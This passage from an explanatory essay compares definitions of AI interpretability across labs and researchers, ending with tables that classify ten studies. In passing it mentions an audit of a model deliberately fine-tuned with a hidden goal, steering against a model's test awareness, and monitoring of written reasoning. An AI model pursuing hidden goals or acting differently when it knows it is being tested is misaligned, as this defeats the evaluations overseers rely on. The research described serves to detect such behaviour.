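Some readers thought the team was giving up something important. One argued that open-ended curiosity often drives the most important scientific work, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. In this reader's view, researchers who must say in advance how their work will help, and who want results within ten years, may never attempt anything comparable. They also complained that much of AI safety had "given up" on fundamental progress, but later clarified that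 the complaint was mainly about other parts of the field.

The team had expected the objection and accepted that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but said that its goal was for AGI to go well and that this didn't require complete understanding. It thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years and highly values research that proves useful in that time. It also thinks researchers can spend months on a fruitless problem out of curiosity, so it aims to check after about two weeks whether an idea is working. The team agrees that some of the field should do undirected basic science, but expects plenty of researchers to choose it anyway because they enjoy it. Its members disagree about how much of this work the field should do.

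Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replied to the team with the story of Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the sky when the practical use for telescopes was spotting ships. Bau runs an academic interpretability lab and divides its research by purpose. Some of the research, which he considers the most pragmatic kind, aims to detect when a model's output differs from what the model represents internally. Some aims to help people learn from AI, and some addresses scientific questions about what thinking and meaning are. Like Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease, a study of how a model represents meaning might be interpretability research without being safety research.

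Leo Gao of OpenAI gave a more technical defence, as his personal view, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it easier to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour, much as a programmer learns more from a debugger than from a few print statements. He also expects AGI to be very different from current models, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working if researchers know why it works.

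Gao's evidence that the ambitious approach is making progress comes from OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues trained new models that were easier to interpret, and explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values and tested whether the model still behaved the same way. These explanations are much simpler, but Gao acknowledges that the comparison is harder because the new models were built to be simple. He also acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers have devised.

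A reader replied that a large model contains too much detail for any person to understand fully. The reader didn't see why Gao called his approach ambitious rather than pragmatic if he would settle for good but incomplete explanations. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position, arguing that each side has noticed something important but missed something else.

The shutdown investigation explained why Gemini behaved as it did, which suggests that DeepMind's team has not abandoned understanding altogether. But the team no longer requires an explanation to describe the network's computations. The critics still have a point about incentives, because if projects must succeed at a practical task to continue, the team may drop work that would have explained a lot about models but had no immediate use.

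### Where companies and researchers draw the line

Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job advertisement, has one of the narrower definitions. It says that "interpretability" has many different meanings and describes the team's mission as reverse-engineering trained models, or discovering how their parameters "map to meaningful algorithms". Anthropic describes circuit tracing, which connects features into a graph of the steps behind an output, as a stepping stone towards that goal. A probe or steering vector doesn't reveal an algorithm by itself. The definition describes what the team hopes to achieve, and an analyst who applied it strictly would exclude some of the team's published work, including natural language autoencoders.

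OpenAI's interpretability team describes itself more broadly. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), the team uses models' internal representations to understand their behaviour and builds models whose representations are easier to understand. Probes and steering could both count as interpretability if researchers used them to explain something. Another team works on monitoring models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* lists that team under alignment and mentions its interest in auditing methods. But OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute listed "CoT interpretability", so an analyst could count research on written reasoning as alignment or interpretability, depending on which document they read.

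Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interpretability by the question researchers ask: how to build a model that people can understand from the start, why a model made a particular decision, or how a model solves a whole class of problems. They call only the third kind "mechanistic". They include probes, but want further experiments to show that the model uses what a probe detects. They discuss steering, monitoring and audits of a model's internals as applications of mechanistic interpretability. Evaluations that use only a model's inputs and outputs fall outside their definition.

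The word "mechanistic" has at least four meanings, which Saphra and Wiegreffe explain in *Mechanistic?* (2024). The narrow technical meaning covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. It excludes tests of behaviour, as well as probes that show only a correlation. The broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals. The other two meanings are cultural. The narrow cultural meaning covers any work by the community of researchers who call their field mechanistic interpretability, many of whom came to it through concern about AI risk. The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research.

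Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. When he and others moved on to language models, academics had already been studying those models' internals for years with similar methods. Whether research was called mechanistic then depended more on who had done it than on how. For example, a 2022 guide by Nanda classed activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes) as mechanistic, but classed the paper that Nanda credited with the technique as non-mechanistic.

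Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the term attracts students and funding, which encourages other researchers to adopt it. A count based on how researchers label their own work could therefore rise even if the work itself didn't change. Classifying old and new papers by the same technical rule would be safer.

Some definitions are stricter than any of these. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a proposal to require a complete causal path from a model's input to its output, which would exclude most early work in the field. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi with four conditions: an explanation must concern the network itself and not the system around it, refer to real things inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could be wrong. Gemini's written reasoning led to a prediction that the researchers tested successfully, but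 their explanation of its behaviour would fail the conditions about the network's internals.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) take a top-down approach that begins with high-level concepts such as honesty, which a network represents across many neurons at once. They describe mechanistic interpretability as a bottom-up approach that begins with neurons and the connections between them. They doubt that circuits could ever explain a network fully, partly because some networks still work after researchers remove entire layers.

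The approach consists of reading and control. To read a concept, researchers give the model texts that contain different amounts of the concept and ask it how much each contains. They record the model's activations and fit a linear model to find the direction that best captures the differences. To find a process such as lying, they compare the model's activations when it does and doesn't carry out the process. They can then monitor the direction or change the activations to control the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues used these methods to make models more honest, and improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 18.1 percentage points. This is good evidence of control, but it doesn't show how the network calculates whether a statement is true.

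Researchers disagree about whether representation engineering belongs to mechanistic interpretability. Zou and colleagues present it as an alternative, but Sharkey and colleagues cite their paper as an example of mechanistic work. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, separates it from both mechanistic interpretability and probing, although reading a concept from activations is similar to probing. Zou and colleagues use "transparency" rather than "interpretability" in their title and abstract, so a count based on a keyword search could miss the paper. The category that Strauss and colleagues used, "Interpretability and Transparency", would include it.

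The table applies these definitions to five kinds of work. Some entries are inferences, because few of the definitions mention all five.

| Definition | Probing | Steering | Reading written reasoning | Behavioural evaluations | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's advertisement | Only if it helps reveal an algorithm | Only if it helps reveal an algorithm | No | No | Only parts that trace mechanisms |
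| OpenAI's advertisement | If it explains behaviour | If it explains behaviour | No | No | Only parts that use internals |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Yes, but needs causal tests | As an application | No | No | As an application, if they use internals |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe, narrow technical sense | Only with causal tests | If it reveals a cause | No | No | Only parts that find causes |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe, broad technical sense | Yes | If it describes internals | No | No | Only parts that describe internals |
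| Zou and colleagues, representation engineering | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only parts that read or control representations |
| DeepMind's new scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if they explain behaviour | If they use internals or explain behaviour |

### Ten pieces of work under three rules

Applying different definitions to the same ten items, listed below, shows how much the share of work counted as interpretability depends on the definition. Most of the items are hard cases, and each counts once however many people worked on it. The results don't estimate interpretability's share of the work at any company or in the field.

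One of the items is an audit by Marks and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. DeepMind's team reports that SAEs were useful for this, but also points out that the researchers received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Bau nevertheless gives the audit as an example of interpretability research.

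Under the first rule, an item counts if its main result explains how something inside the model causes a behaviour. Under the second, it counts if the researchers read or changed the model's internals for any purpose. Under the third, it counts if its main result explains the model's behaviour, whatever the method.

| Item | Explains a mechanism | Uses model internals | Explains behaviour by any means |
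|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's emotion-concepts study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini's probes | No | Yes | No |
| Steering against test awareness | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden-objective audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Persona vectors | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's debugging with SAEs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | No | No | Yes |
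| Purely behavioural evaluation | No | No | No |
| **Share** | **30%** | **80%** | **60%** |

Only four of the ten items get the same answer under all three rules. The emotion study and OpenAI's debugging count as explaining a mechanism because the researchers found internal representations linked to a behaviour, then changed those representations to show that they affected the behaviour. The work on test awareness and persona vectors also used steering, but mainly to control or monitor the model. Monitoring written reasoning counts as explanation because DeepMind's team classes reading it as black-box interpretability.

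Another analyst could reasonably disagree with several of these answers. Someone who required a step-by-step chain of causes might accept only circuit tracing as explaining a mechanism, which would lower the first share to 10%. Someone who thought any successful steering reveals part of a mechanism would add test awareness and persona vectors, which would raise that share to 50%. The third share would fall to 50% without the monitoring of written reasoning, which may only flag bad behaviour, as a probe does. It would rise to 80% if the analyst kept the monitoring and added test awareness, which helped explain why Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the original test, and persona vectors, which helped explain changes during fine-tuning.

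Two analysts could therefore both report 50% while counting different items. One might count every item that reveals a mechanism, including through steering, while the other counts every item that explains behaviour, except the monitoring of written reasoning. Each would count five items, but only three would be the same.

The choice between DeepMind's old and new definitions changes the count even more. Given the answers in the table, five of the ten items count as interpretability under the team's old scope, which covers work that both uses internals and explains behaviour. Nine count under the new scope, which covers work that does at least one of the two.
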